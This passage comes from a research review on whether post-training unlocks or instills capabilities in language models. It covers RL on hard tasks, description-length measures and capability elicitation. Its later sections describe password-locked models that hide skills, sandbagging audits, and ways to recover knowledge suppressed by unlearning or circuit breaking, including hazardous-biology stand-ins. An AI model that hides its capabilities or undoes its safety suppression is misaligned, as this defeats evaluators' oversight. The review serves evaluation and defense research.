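What the model learned from RL may have been modest. Sun and colleagues print one of the untrained model's attempts at the blue-red-red-red puzzle, which already outlines a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the sequence has appeared. But the attempt leaves out the node types that the language requires. It also rejects the robot at the first wrong color instead of continuing to look for the sequence, so it would wrongly reject red-blue-red-red-red. The trained model's program follows the same plan without these mistakes. This suggests that RL taught the model to carry out a familiar idea in a language it couldn't yet write. A few worked programs in the prompt might have done the same, and testing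 that would show how much of the gain came from unlocking abilities the model already had.

To study transfer, Sun and colleagues used another task, in which the model writes a program that predicts the position of a bouncing object. The model could already solve some of the basic problems, so they used pass/fail rewards from the start. After RL on six types of basic problem, these were its success rates on new problems:

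| Test problems | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic, same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two familiar effects combined, such as a box that both rotates and moves | 60–70% |
| Special cases with perfectly repeating motion | Near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before RL. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combine more easily in code than in OMEGA's mathematics problems, because a programmer can often merge two pieces of code without a new idea. They say the repeating cases require the model to discover a new principle. These results show how far learning generalizes from a half-solved task, but not whether what the model learned on HAS would help it with anything else.

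### Easier versions of the task

Prakash and Buvanesh used a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten points each. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got a list of the connections and had to give the path from the center to the tip of one branch. The model earned no reward during training with ordinary RL or with any of three methods meant for tasks with rare rewards.

Two of the special methods reward individual steps, but unlike DELTA's partial credit, they judge a step by how much it changes the chance of a correct final answer. If no attempt ever succeeds, that chance is zero before and after every step. Test cases can rank wrong programs even when no one has written a correct one, which probably explains why partial credit helped in one experiment and not in the other. Prakash and Buvanesh also used a stronger model, which solved about 85% of these graphs, to judge the steps. The trained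 model then got a signal about 60% of the time, but its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

As mentioned earlier, the model did learn once they added easier graphs to the training set, with no change to the RL algorithm. But only some easier graphs helped:

| Easier graphs added | Were the hard graphs solved after RL? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 points | Yes | Probably learned to search one branch, go back and try another |
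| 2 branches of 5 points | No | Often tried only two branches, then answered |
| 5 branches of 2 points | No | Looked up the answer in the list of connections |
| All three kinds | Yes | Learned to solve every kind |

A model trained only on the graphs with five branches of five points solved about 65% of the hard graphs. So the model learned most of the skill on a task it could sometimes solve, then used it on one it had never solved. A researcher who studied only the easier graphs could have called the gain unlocking.

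The model wrote all the correct answers itself, so this too was discovery. The outside help was the choice of practice problems, and choosing well can take a lot of knowledge. In a similar comparison in DELTA, Sun and colleagues gave two copies of a model some basic training, then trained one on puzzles about recognizing color patterns and the other on puzzles about comparing binary numbers. The two families were about equally difficult, but only the first prepared the model for HAS. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every difficulty available, which avoids having to choose. However, they tested this with one small model on one kind of graph and say it may not carry over to mathematics or code.

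Ordinary mathematics problems are harder to simplify. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes a method that takes problems a model has failed 64 times and rewrites them in easier formats. After fine-tuning on correct answers to the rewritten problems, the model also did better on the originals. Some of these gains were on problems the model had trained on in rewritten form, so it could partly have remembered the answers.

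### Help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a small amount of teaching to RL. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, in three rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. They gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and sorted the problems by how long the first success took.
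2. They picked 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. Some had taken more than 32 attempts, and others had no success in 256. A teacher model wrote solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them.
3. They ran GRPO on a range of problems that included enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Cai and colleagues report that average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed in every attempt, but the paper's totals imply that 38 other problems went from solved to unsolved.

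The starting scores are suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 9.2% of MATH500 in a single attempt here, compared with 32.5% in *Mirage or Method?*. Qwen3-8B solved none of AIME 2024 with one attempt and 23.3% with 256, yet the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 76.0% for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. One possible cause is a limit on answer length. *POPE* (2026) warns that cutting off long answers makes pass@k look too low, and it allowed up to 32,000 tokens when deciding which problems were hard. If answers were cut off here, the models could already solve many of the "unsolved" problems. The problem counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems but Cai and colleagues count 86.

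It is also unclear what RL contributed. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the starting models and with ordinary RL, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. Distillation widened coverage in Yue and colleagues' tests, so much of the improvement may have come from the teacher's solutions. But each model was given only 60 to 103 of them, which probably didn't include a method for every newly solved problem. The teacher was prompted to check its work halfway through and consider an alternative approach. The models may mostly have learned these habits, which would be closer to unlocking, as in LIMO. Either way, the first correct solutions to the hardest training problems came from outside the models, so the experiment can't show that the models discovered them through RL.

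*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems that its model had never solved and extracted outlines of the reasoning from frontier models' solutions. When the prompt included help based on these outlines, the model solved 78 of the problems at least once, without further training. It could evidently do most of the work on those problems but was missing the plan, or some step in it. Developers use similar help in practice. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes putting partial solution sketches into the prompts for hard problems and revealing less of them as training went on.

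The base model can sometimes supply the solutions used to train it. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) chose problems on which the base model had almost no success in 512 attempts, then found correct solutions mostly by continuing to sample the same model. It used the beginnings of these solutions as starting points for RL. With a larger sampling budget, the same problems would have counted as half-solved, and any gain on them as unlocking.

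### Tasks chosen because a model can learn them

Studies favorable to RL can also have a selection bias. Zhang and colleagues combined a base model with its RL-trained version and found eight problems that the combination solved at least once in 16 attempts, while each model alone failed all 16. The combination's success rate on these problems was 9.4% in those attempts but fell to 3.6% with 256 attempts, because they had picked problems on which the combination had been lucky. They sensibly declined to count these problems as evidence of a new ability.

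Researchers can make the same mistake when choosing whole tasks. Manufactoria has exact, graded rewards that take little compute, and one method solves every puzzle in its HAS family. This helps explain why success rose so suddenly. It also means that going from 0% to 100% on 100 test puzzles is closer to one discovery than to 100. The same partial-credit reward never produced a complete solution on another family, PREPEND, which asks for a program that puts given colors at the front of the tape. The star graphs also have a simple general method, since working backward from the destination never requires a choice between branches.

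*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), which describes RL with partial solutions from a teacher, is a clear example of this selection. The researchers began with 147 problems that their model had failed 64 times, discarded the 11 that the teacher couldn't solve, and kept the 128 shortest of the remaining 136 examples. Training on these improved the model's pass@k on AIME problems at every k up to 256. Filtering problems this way is reasonable for building a training set, but it removes the ones on which the method was most likely to fail.

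None of this weakens the claim that RL can instill a capability, because one good example is enough to show that it can. To learn how often this happens, researchers need to choose tasks without regard to whether RL would succeed on them.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. It measured the share of problems that the RL model solved but the starting model failed in all eight attempts, minus the share for which the reverse was true. This net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of the 144 physics problems that Yang checked because only the RL model had solved them, about five (3.5%) held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions. In a separate small experiment, Yang gave an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved,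 but couldn't show that this helped on new problems more than ordinary RL did.

These figures probably understate what RL could do under better conditions. The released models had trained on competition mathematics with fairly standard recipes, and their starting models had already learned from stronger models. The main physics set also left out problems that one of Yang's starting models never solved, though Yang checked the result on 671 unfiltered problems. New abilities therefore seem to be rare under ordinary training, but RL could still produce them when researchers set out to do so.

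Some practical tasks are exceptions. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. Before RL, the fine-tuned model failed all 256 attempts on 43 of 300 problems. After RL, it solved 33 of those 43 and failed only one problem it had solved before. Luck can't explain a split of 33 to 1, although some of the 33 may have had a success rate of up to about 1% before RL.

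A small net gain can also hide new successes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed mathematics problems that a base model had failed 256 times. The model began solving some of them early in ordinary RL training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had previously solved. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

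Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's. They scored a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, so the model could learn to avoid the answers it tried even when all eight were wrong. The model could probably solve many of these problems occasionally, so the result is better evidence for training on rarely solved problems than for training on impossible ones.

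*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the conflicting results. Training on hard problems can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easy ones. On unfamiliar tasks the model forgets little, so pass@k can rise. In subjects where the model has already been trained heavily, the losses can outweigh the gains.

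## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

Unlocking an ability should take very little information, much less than instilling a new one. Some researchers therefore count the bits that fine-tuning adds, and find far fewer for skills a model has already learned than for skills it has not. But this count has the same weakness as program length, because a very small missing piece can make a task impossible.

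### Paying for each answer

The usual way to measure this information is prequential coding. Suppose Alice has 1,000 questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have the same model. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code that uses shorter messages for answers to which the model assigns a higher probability. By the log₂(1/p) rule given earlier, an answer takes 2 bits at a probability of 25% and 0.2 bits at 87%. Alice and Bob then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the next one. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, without her having sent him any weights.

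The prequential description length is the total number of bits Alice sends:

MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss in bits on question xᵢ with answer yᵢ, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights after training on the first i − 1 examples. The loss on each answer is measured before the model trains on it, so memorizing the answer can't reduce the loss counted for it. In practice, the total is the training loss summed over the first pass through the data.

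Even the finished model will be unsure of some answers, so part of this total is not information it has learned. Donoway and colleagues subtract that part to get the excess description length:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test

where n is the number of training examples and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones.

Two hypothetical models answer questions with four options. Each starts with a 25% chance of being right and ends with 87%. One needs only five examples to get there, while the other's loss falls evenly over all 1,000.

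| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss during training | 2 bits on the first 5 examples, then 0.2 | Falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.2 |
| Sum of losses (MDL) | 209 bits | 1,100 bits |
| 1,000 × final test loss | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| EDL | 9 bits | 900 bits |

These models match in accuracy both before and after training, but their EDL differs by a factor of 100. This suggests that training brought out an ability the faster learner already had and taught the slower learner a new one.

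Small EDL values are hard to measure on large datasets. If the loss varies by about half a bit from question to question, the sum over 1,000 questions will vary by about 16 bits between samples, which is more than the quick learner's EDL. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting the variance. Using fewer examples, or averaging over many small samples, would also help.

### Four toy models

Donoway and colleagues use simple models to show how people could misread EDL. In the first, the answers are random, like coin flips. Alice uses 1 bit for each of 1,000 answers, and each new answer still takes 1 bit with the finished model, so EDL is zero. This keeps memorization or training effort alone from counting as learning. For the same reason, EDL hardly registers isolated facts. If a model memorizes 1,000 people's phone numbers and is tested on other people's, EDL will be about zero, although the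 model has clearly learned something.

The second toy model shows how one example can settle a rule. Suppose a model is choosing among eight possible rules, each of which gives a different answer to the first question. The first answer takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the rule, so the model gets every later question right. EDL is only 3 bits, but the model saves bits on each of those questions, so a little information can bring a large improvement.

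A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so on average it can't convey more than 1 bit about the rule. Donoway and colleagues go too far when they add that it can convey many bits. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts a "yes", a "yes" does convey 10 bits, but the answer will almost always be "no".

They take this toy model as a picture of unlocking, in which the example determines which of its existing abilities the model uses. But the toy model describes learning the length of a lorn, the invented unit of distance, equally well. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,000 possible lengths, one worked example can identify the right one by supplying about 10 bits. Selecting one of 1,000 existing abilities would take the same number of bits. A low EDL therefore can't prove that the model was missing nothing.

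In the third toy model, training teaches a rule that applies only to rare inputs. If the rule saves 2 bits on 1% of questions, the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. A model with a low EDL may therefore still have learned something important, since the dangerous part of a skill may lie in that 1%. A researcher who tested only on the rare questions would find an average gain 100 times as large, so the choice of tasks affects this measure too.

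If every training answer begins "The answer is", the model soon learns the phrase, and those words then take few bits to encode. EDL rises quickly at first as a result, even if the model is no better at choosing the answer. To separate format from ability, researchers can score only the answer itself or teach the format beforehand.

### Training a handful of parameters

Limiting how many parameters training can change is a cruder way to limit how much information it can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) did this by training small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across tasks, model families and model sizes.

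At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 400 bytes, so the model must already have had most of the abilities the task required, as with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' short programs. However, part of the gap may have come from the pre-trained model answering in the wrong format. Closing half the gap could then mean little more than fixing the format, which would still be unlocking, but not a very interesting kind.

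Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reported a similar result for an older model, RoBERTa. They trained only 200 parameters and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model could get a good part of the way there by always answering "yes", because about two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC do mean the same thing.

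These experiments show that some gains from fine-tuning need very little information. To tell whether fine-tuning unlocks skills a model already has or instills new ones, researchers also have to show that skills the model lacks need much more information.

### Teaching the skill first

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, makes that comparison using EDL. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It found that unlocking took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked much of the best performance the model could reach.

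Unlocking and teaching also left different patterns as the training set grew, which Donoway and colleagues describe in terms of EDL per example. With unlocking, EDL per example falls steadily, because the model learns nearly everything from the first few examples. With teaching, it rises at first. For the slow learner above, it is 0.09 bits after 100 examples and 0.9 bits after 1,000, then falls back to 0.09 bits after 10,000, once there is nothing left to learn.

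If researchers call an ability latent because its EDL is low, they can't then use it as evidence that latent abilities have low EDL. The best way to avoid this circular reasoning is to control what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues describe such an experiment from a companion study of Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. Teaching a model a skill first, such as multiplication in operator notation, changed the target task from the teaching pattern to the unlocking pattern and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

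This is the best evidence for the method. The target task stayed the same and only the earlier training changed, so EDL does depend on the abilities a model already has. But the comparison covers only two clear cases, a skill taught just beforehand and a skill not taught at all. Many disputed cases lie in between, such as a base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained not to show a known ability unless the prompt contains a password. Measuring EDL on such models would offer another check.

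Donoway and colleagues also report how much information an adapter, a small set of added weights, can absorb before it does worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when unlocking an ability and more than 1 bit when teaching one. An adapter with 10,000 parameters would therefore reach its limit at 100 to 1,000 bits for unlocking and above 10,000 bits for teaching.

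One possible explanation for unlocking's lower limit is that teaching uses the adapter mainly for storage, while unlocking uses it to steer abilities stored elsewhere. An adapter could run out of ways to steer long before its storage is full. The figure for teaching is plausible as a storage limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, though they studied whole models, not adapters. Donoway and colleagues say the exact limits and the reasons for them remain open questions.

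### A difference of degree

The patterns that Donoway and colleagues describe don't require a sharp boundary between unlocking and instilling. Their own mathematics shows that teaching can produce both. In a fifth toy model, a task consists of K separate pieces of knowledge, all of which the model lacks. Each training example teaches one piece, chosen at random, and knowing a piece saves Δ bits on each question that needs it. EDL per example is then approximately

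EDL / n = (KΔ / n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

which is highest when n is about 1.79 times K. If each piece saves 1 bit, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | EDL per example, 5 missing pieces | EDL per example, 1,000 missing pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 100 | 0.05 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.005 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 bits | 0.10 bits |

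With five missing pieces, EDL per example peaks at about nine examples. Researchers whose smallest training set had ten examples would see only the steady fall that supposedly indicates unlocking, even though the model had to learn every piece. Format learning can cause the opposite error, because in Donoway and colleagues' derivation, EDL per example rises while the model learns the format, just as it does when the model learns a new skill.

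The experiments with few parameters don't reveal a natural boundary either. *Quantifying Elicitation* found that the gap closes along a logistic curve, a smooth S shape, as more parameters are trained. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found sharp transitions, but only in very small models, and the number of trained dimensions needed depended on the task. A small image model needed more for CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of image, than for CIFAR-10, which has ten. So a task can need more trained parameters simply because it is harder, and a sharp transition wouldn't necessarily mark the point where instilling begins.

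A model can use some of its knowledge more readily than the rest. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tested this with 11 language models and 70 relations, such as which continent a city is in. The researchers replaced each original answer with an arbitrary label, such as "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the models on some of the subjects (here, cities) without telling them what the labels meant, then tested whether the models labeled the rest correctly.

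How well this worked depended strongly on how easily a linear readout could recover the original relation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, even after the researchers controlled for how accurately the model answered questions about that relation. Two models could therefore answer questions about the same facts equally accurately and still need different amounts of training to use those facts in a new way.

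The experiment also shows that training can unlock existing knowledge and instill new information together. The models could already group cities by continent, but their earlier training could not have included the label "zebra" for Asia. If there were six continents and six known labels, there would be 720 possible assignments, and specifying the right one would take about 9.5 bits. Training would have to add those bits before the model could apply its existing knowledge.

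Mixed tasks are easy to misread because EDL gives a single total. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training questions need only the quick learner's five examples, while the other 100 need a separate skill that the model learns as slowly as the slow learner did. Each group contributes 9 bits to EDL. The second contributes so little because the model has barely begun to learn the skill after 100 examples. Overall accuracy rises from 25% to 81% for a total of 18 bits, so a researcher would probably conclude that fine-tuning had unlocked the whole task. But accuracy on the 100 harder questions has risen only from 25% to 28%. Calculating EDL separately for each kind of question would reveal this, provided the researcher knew how to divide them.

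*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found a mixture of memorization and apparent unlocking in a single task, matching terms from Gene Ontology, a catalog of biological concepts, with their identifiers. After fine-tuning on some of the pairs, the model got 5.8% of 379 other terms right that it had previously got wrong. It was much more likely to succeed on terms whose identifiers it had sometimes produced before training, when its answers were sampled with more randomness. Some of these gains were probably unlocking, since the model already had a chance of giving the right answer. Because so little of the training carried over to new terms, EDL would miss most of the identifiers the model had memorized.

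### When the training method changes

EDL also depends on how the model is trained. Suppose someone sets the learning rate so low that the quick learner needs 50 examples instead of five. Its EDL rises from 9 bits to 90, although it knew just as much at the start. A high EDL can therefore result from inefficient training or from missing knowledge.

Donoway and colleagues consider EDL's dependence on the training method a feature, because methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. They recommend using the same method for every comparison. But one learning rate may suit some models much better than others, so it would be safer to try several and compare each model's lowest EDL among the runs that reach the same final performance.

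Changing from supervised fine-tuning to RL can make an even larger difference to how small an update a task seems to need. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with very small adapters:

| Trained parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

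The 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so this is strong evidence of unlocking. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. A researcher who used only supervised fine-tuning could easily have greatly overestimated what the model was missing.

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes a model learn everything in the example solutions, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right. RL rewards only success, so irrelevant details tend to cancel out over many attempts. EDL calculated on whole written solutions would have a similar problem, since it would also count the information in their wording. Morris and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own solutions might behave differently.

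The size of the gain is less certain. Another comparison in the paper, which takes its starting scores from an earlier study, puts the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before RL and 91.8% after RL with 13 parameters. The gain would then be 3.6 points instead of 15, and much of the difference between those two figures could come from the prompt or the scoring. Harder tests give better evidence that the small adapters worked. Across six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

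EDL doesn't carry over directly to RL. In RL the model writes its own answers and receives rewards, so Alice has no given answers to send. Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning and say RL needs further work.

Counting the information in the rewards is a poor substitute. A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of one in 1,000, the average is about 0.01 bits. This measure would therefore be biased toward tasks the model solves about half the time. It would also greatly overstate how much information a model retains. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K training used about 90,000 attempts, whose rewards contained tens of thousands of bits, but the smallest successful adapters could store only a few hundred bits.

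Researchers can measure the information in a trained adapter whatever method trained it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compressed adapters by rounding each parameter to one of five values. The mathematics adapter took 7,726 bits and the code adapter took 3,426. These figures are upper limits on how much information each adapter stores, like the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to measure task complexity. Both adapters had the same number of parameters, and the mathematics adapter took more bits because its parameters were spread more evenly over the five values. The difference doesn't show that RL taught the model more mathematics than coding.

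*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proposes a way to measure the information added through a prompt and through fine-tuning in the same units. It also splits each saving in code length into bits stored and bits used. In Anna's problem with lorns, the model would have to store the length of a lorn, but it could use the division it already knew. If researchers can measure that split reliably, they may be able to identify a small missing piece of knowledge in cases that would look like unlocking if they used EDL alone.

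## Tests on models known to have or lack a capability

Another way to tell whether post-training unlocks an ability or instills it is to fine-tune models known to have or lack that ability. Researchers either hide an ability that a model demonstrably has or keep the relevant material out of its training, then compare how the two kinds of model respond to fine-tuning. Models usually recover a hidden ability faster than they learn a missing one. But this difference in speed is less reliable than it looks, and the best evidence comes from fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain the test answers.

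### Skills locked behind a password

A password-locked model solves problems well when the prompt contains a certain password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models and tried to recover the hidden skills without the password. Good answers with the password prove that the model still has the skill, because the password is an arbitrary phrase and can't supply the skill the way a French dictionary in a prompt might help a model translate.

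Greenblatt and colleagues used five tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, answering multiple-choice questions from a broad exam called MMLU, and applying simple functions in sequence. On tasks that called for long answers, fine-tuning on one correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter does. Counting examples is therefore a cruder measure than excess description length, which counts bits.

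One worked solution can't teach a model competition mathematics. Pythia-1B, the weak model that the locked model imitated, was trained on good solutions to about 1,250 problems from the same collection and was still very bad at them. But Pythia-1B is much smaller than the locked model, so the comparison is only rough.

Fine-tuning on one subject also restored skills in others. With 512 examples from a single branch of mathematics, the locked model usually did about as well on the other branches as after training on all branches. Unlocking carried over between mathematics and code. It also carried over when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

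Locked models trained on solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often performed far worse than they could with the password, regardless of the number of solutions. An evaluator who had only those solutions would have underestimated the models.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL that rewarded correct answers without showing the model any good examples. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and hardly ever reached a right answer, so there was little to reward. RL can therefore fail to bring out an ability that a model is known to have. When RL makes no progress on an unsolved task, the model may lack the ability, or it may just never have used it during training.

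*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more techniques and used a tougher lock. It was based on circuit breaking, a safety method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from models with either the ordinary or the tougher lock, but activation steering, which directly changes the model's internal activity while it answers, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning could undo the tougher lock.

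It may be easier to prompt a model into choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question than to keep it writing good code for a whole program. Greenblatt and colleagues found the reverse with fine-tuning, where the model learned more from one program than from many answer letters. The two studies used different locks, so this explanation is tentative. But an evaluator who has checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions has little reason to trust it on code.

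An improvement after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model had a hidden capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model tested, but sometimes also improved models with no hidden capability.

### Models that never saw the material

Experiments on locked models show how a hidden ability responds to training, but not how a missing one would. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison of the two cases in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on English text only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. Pass@k would have shown hardly any difference between them.

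When both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Copying doesn't explain the faster learning, so the formerly bilingual model must have kept something from its earlier training. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

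This is direct evidence for Donoway and colleagues' point that a latent ability can look like a missing one. But it is an extreme case, because half of the bilingual model's original training text was Korean. A subject that made up a tiny part of the training data might leave a much weaker trace.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained some models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about biology that could be misused. In another model, trained on unfiltered data, they suppressed the same knowledge afterwards by circuit breaking. Their test questions cover a less harmful stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

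O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the suppressed and filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the suppressed subject. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Because the articles didn't teach the missing material, the suppressed models must have recovered knowledge they already had. When the fine-tuning text was about the subject itself, the effect of filtering lasted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the effect of safeguards added after pre-training.

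The filtered models had not become wholly ignorant, however, and how ignorant they looked depended on the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer options alone, without seeing the question. These are the scores of their own models, where guessing at random would give 25%:

| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
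|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Filtering lowered the score by 24 points on the guessable questions but by less than 9 on the rest. Perhaps good guessing also requires some familiarity with the subject's vocabulary. The filtered model did better than chance even on the harder questions. Its score fell to chance when O'Brien and colleagues removed the options from the prompt and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer.

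The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could still read about the subject and use facts they lacked. Filtering therefore produces a model that lacks certain knowledge, but not necessarily one that lacks a skill.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical content. They compared these models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge. They trained all of these models on medical text until each predicted it as well as an unfiltered model.

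The unlearned model reached that point first, although it had started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But its advantage depended heavily on the filter. A model trained with every identified medical word blanked out needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, while a model trained without the documents classified as medical needed only 1.5 times as much. The second model could still have learned some medicine from passing mentions in other documents. According to *DETER* (2026), a later study that uses filtering as its main baseline, Rathi and Radford also found that starting to ignore medical words later in pre-training suppressed the knowledge less.

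A factor of 13 would be a useful clue to whether an unfamiliar model had a hidden ability, but a factor of 1.5 would be almost useless because ordinary differences in the data or training settings could easily produce it.

### When relearning speed misleads

Fast recovery can mean that the missing material is easy to teach. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance with far less computing power than the original training. The filtered models had never seen those sequences, so fast recovery alone doesn't prove that fine-tuning unlocked an existing ability. The models probably also used some of what they had learned from other proteins, so the recovery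 drew on both old and new knowledge.

A more basic problem, raised by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, is that two sets of weights can give exactly the same outputs and still learn at different speeds, because fine-tuning updates the weights. Rosati and colleagues showed this with O'Brien and colleagues' models. After 293 updates, the filtered model had reached 58.5% on the training questions and the unfiltered model 68.9%. A version of the filtered model with different weights but the same outputs reached 69.3%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

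They conclude that the filtered models' apparent resistance is an artifact of how the weights represent the model, which goes somewhat too far. On questions outside the training set, the faster version of the filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54.0% against 60.0%). With only three runs of each, that gap may be due to chance, but we would expect it if the unfiltered model had knowledge that the training questions didn't supply.

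This objection also doesn't undermine positive results from fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. If a model recovers specific facts after fine-tuning on unrelated articles, it must already have had them, because no difference in weights would let it learn facts that the articles don't contain. A model that doesn't recover the facts may still have them, since different weights might delay the return of suppressed knowledge.

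### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

Deeb and Roger (2024) turned this reasoning into a general test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrain an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others.

Suppose a model has learned the birth years of 100 invented people. After unlearning, it gets only 25% of four-option questions about them right, no better than guessing. Researchers then retrain it on 80 of the people and ask about the other 20. One person's birth year can't be inferred from another's, so if unlearning had erased all the years, the model should get about 5 of the 20 right. Suppose it gets 17 right. Guessing would get 17 or more right only about once in 34 million tries. The retraining data didn't contain those 20 people's birth years, so they must still have been in the weights, and retraining only got the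 model to use them again.

If the researchers had retrained the model on all 100 people, the same 17 correct answers would have shown nothing, because the model could have learned the years during retraining.

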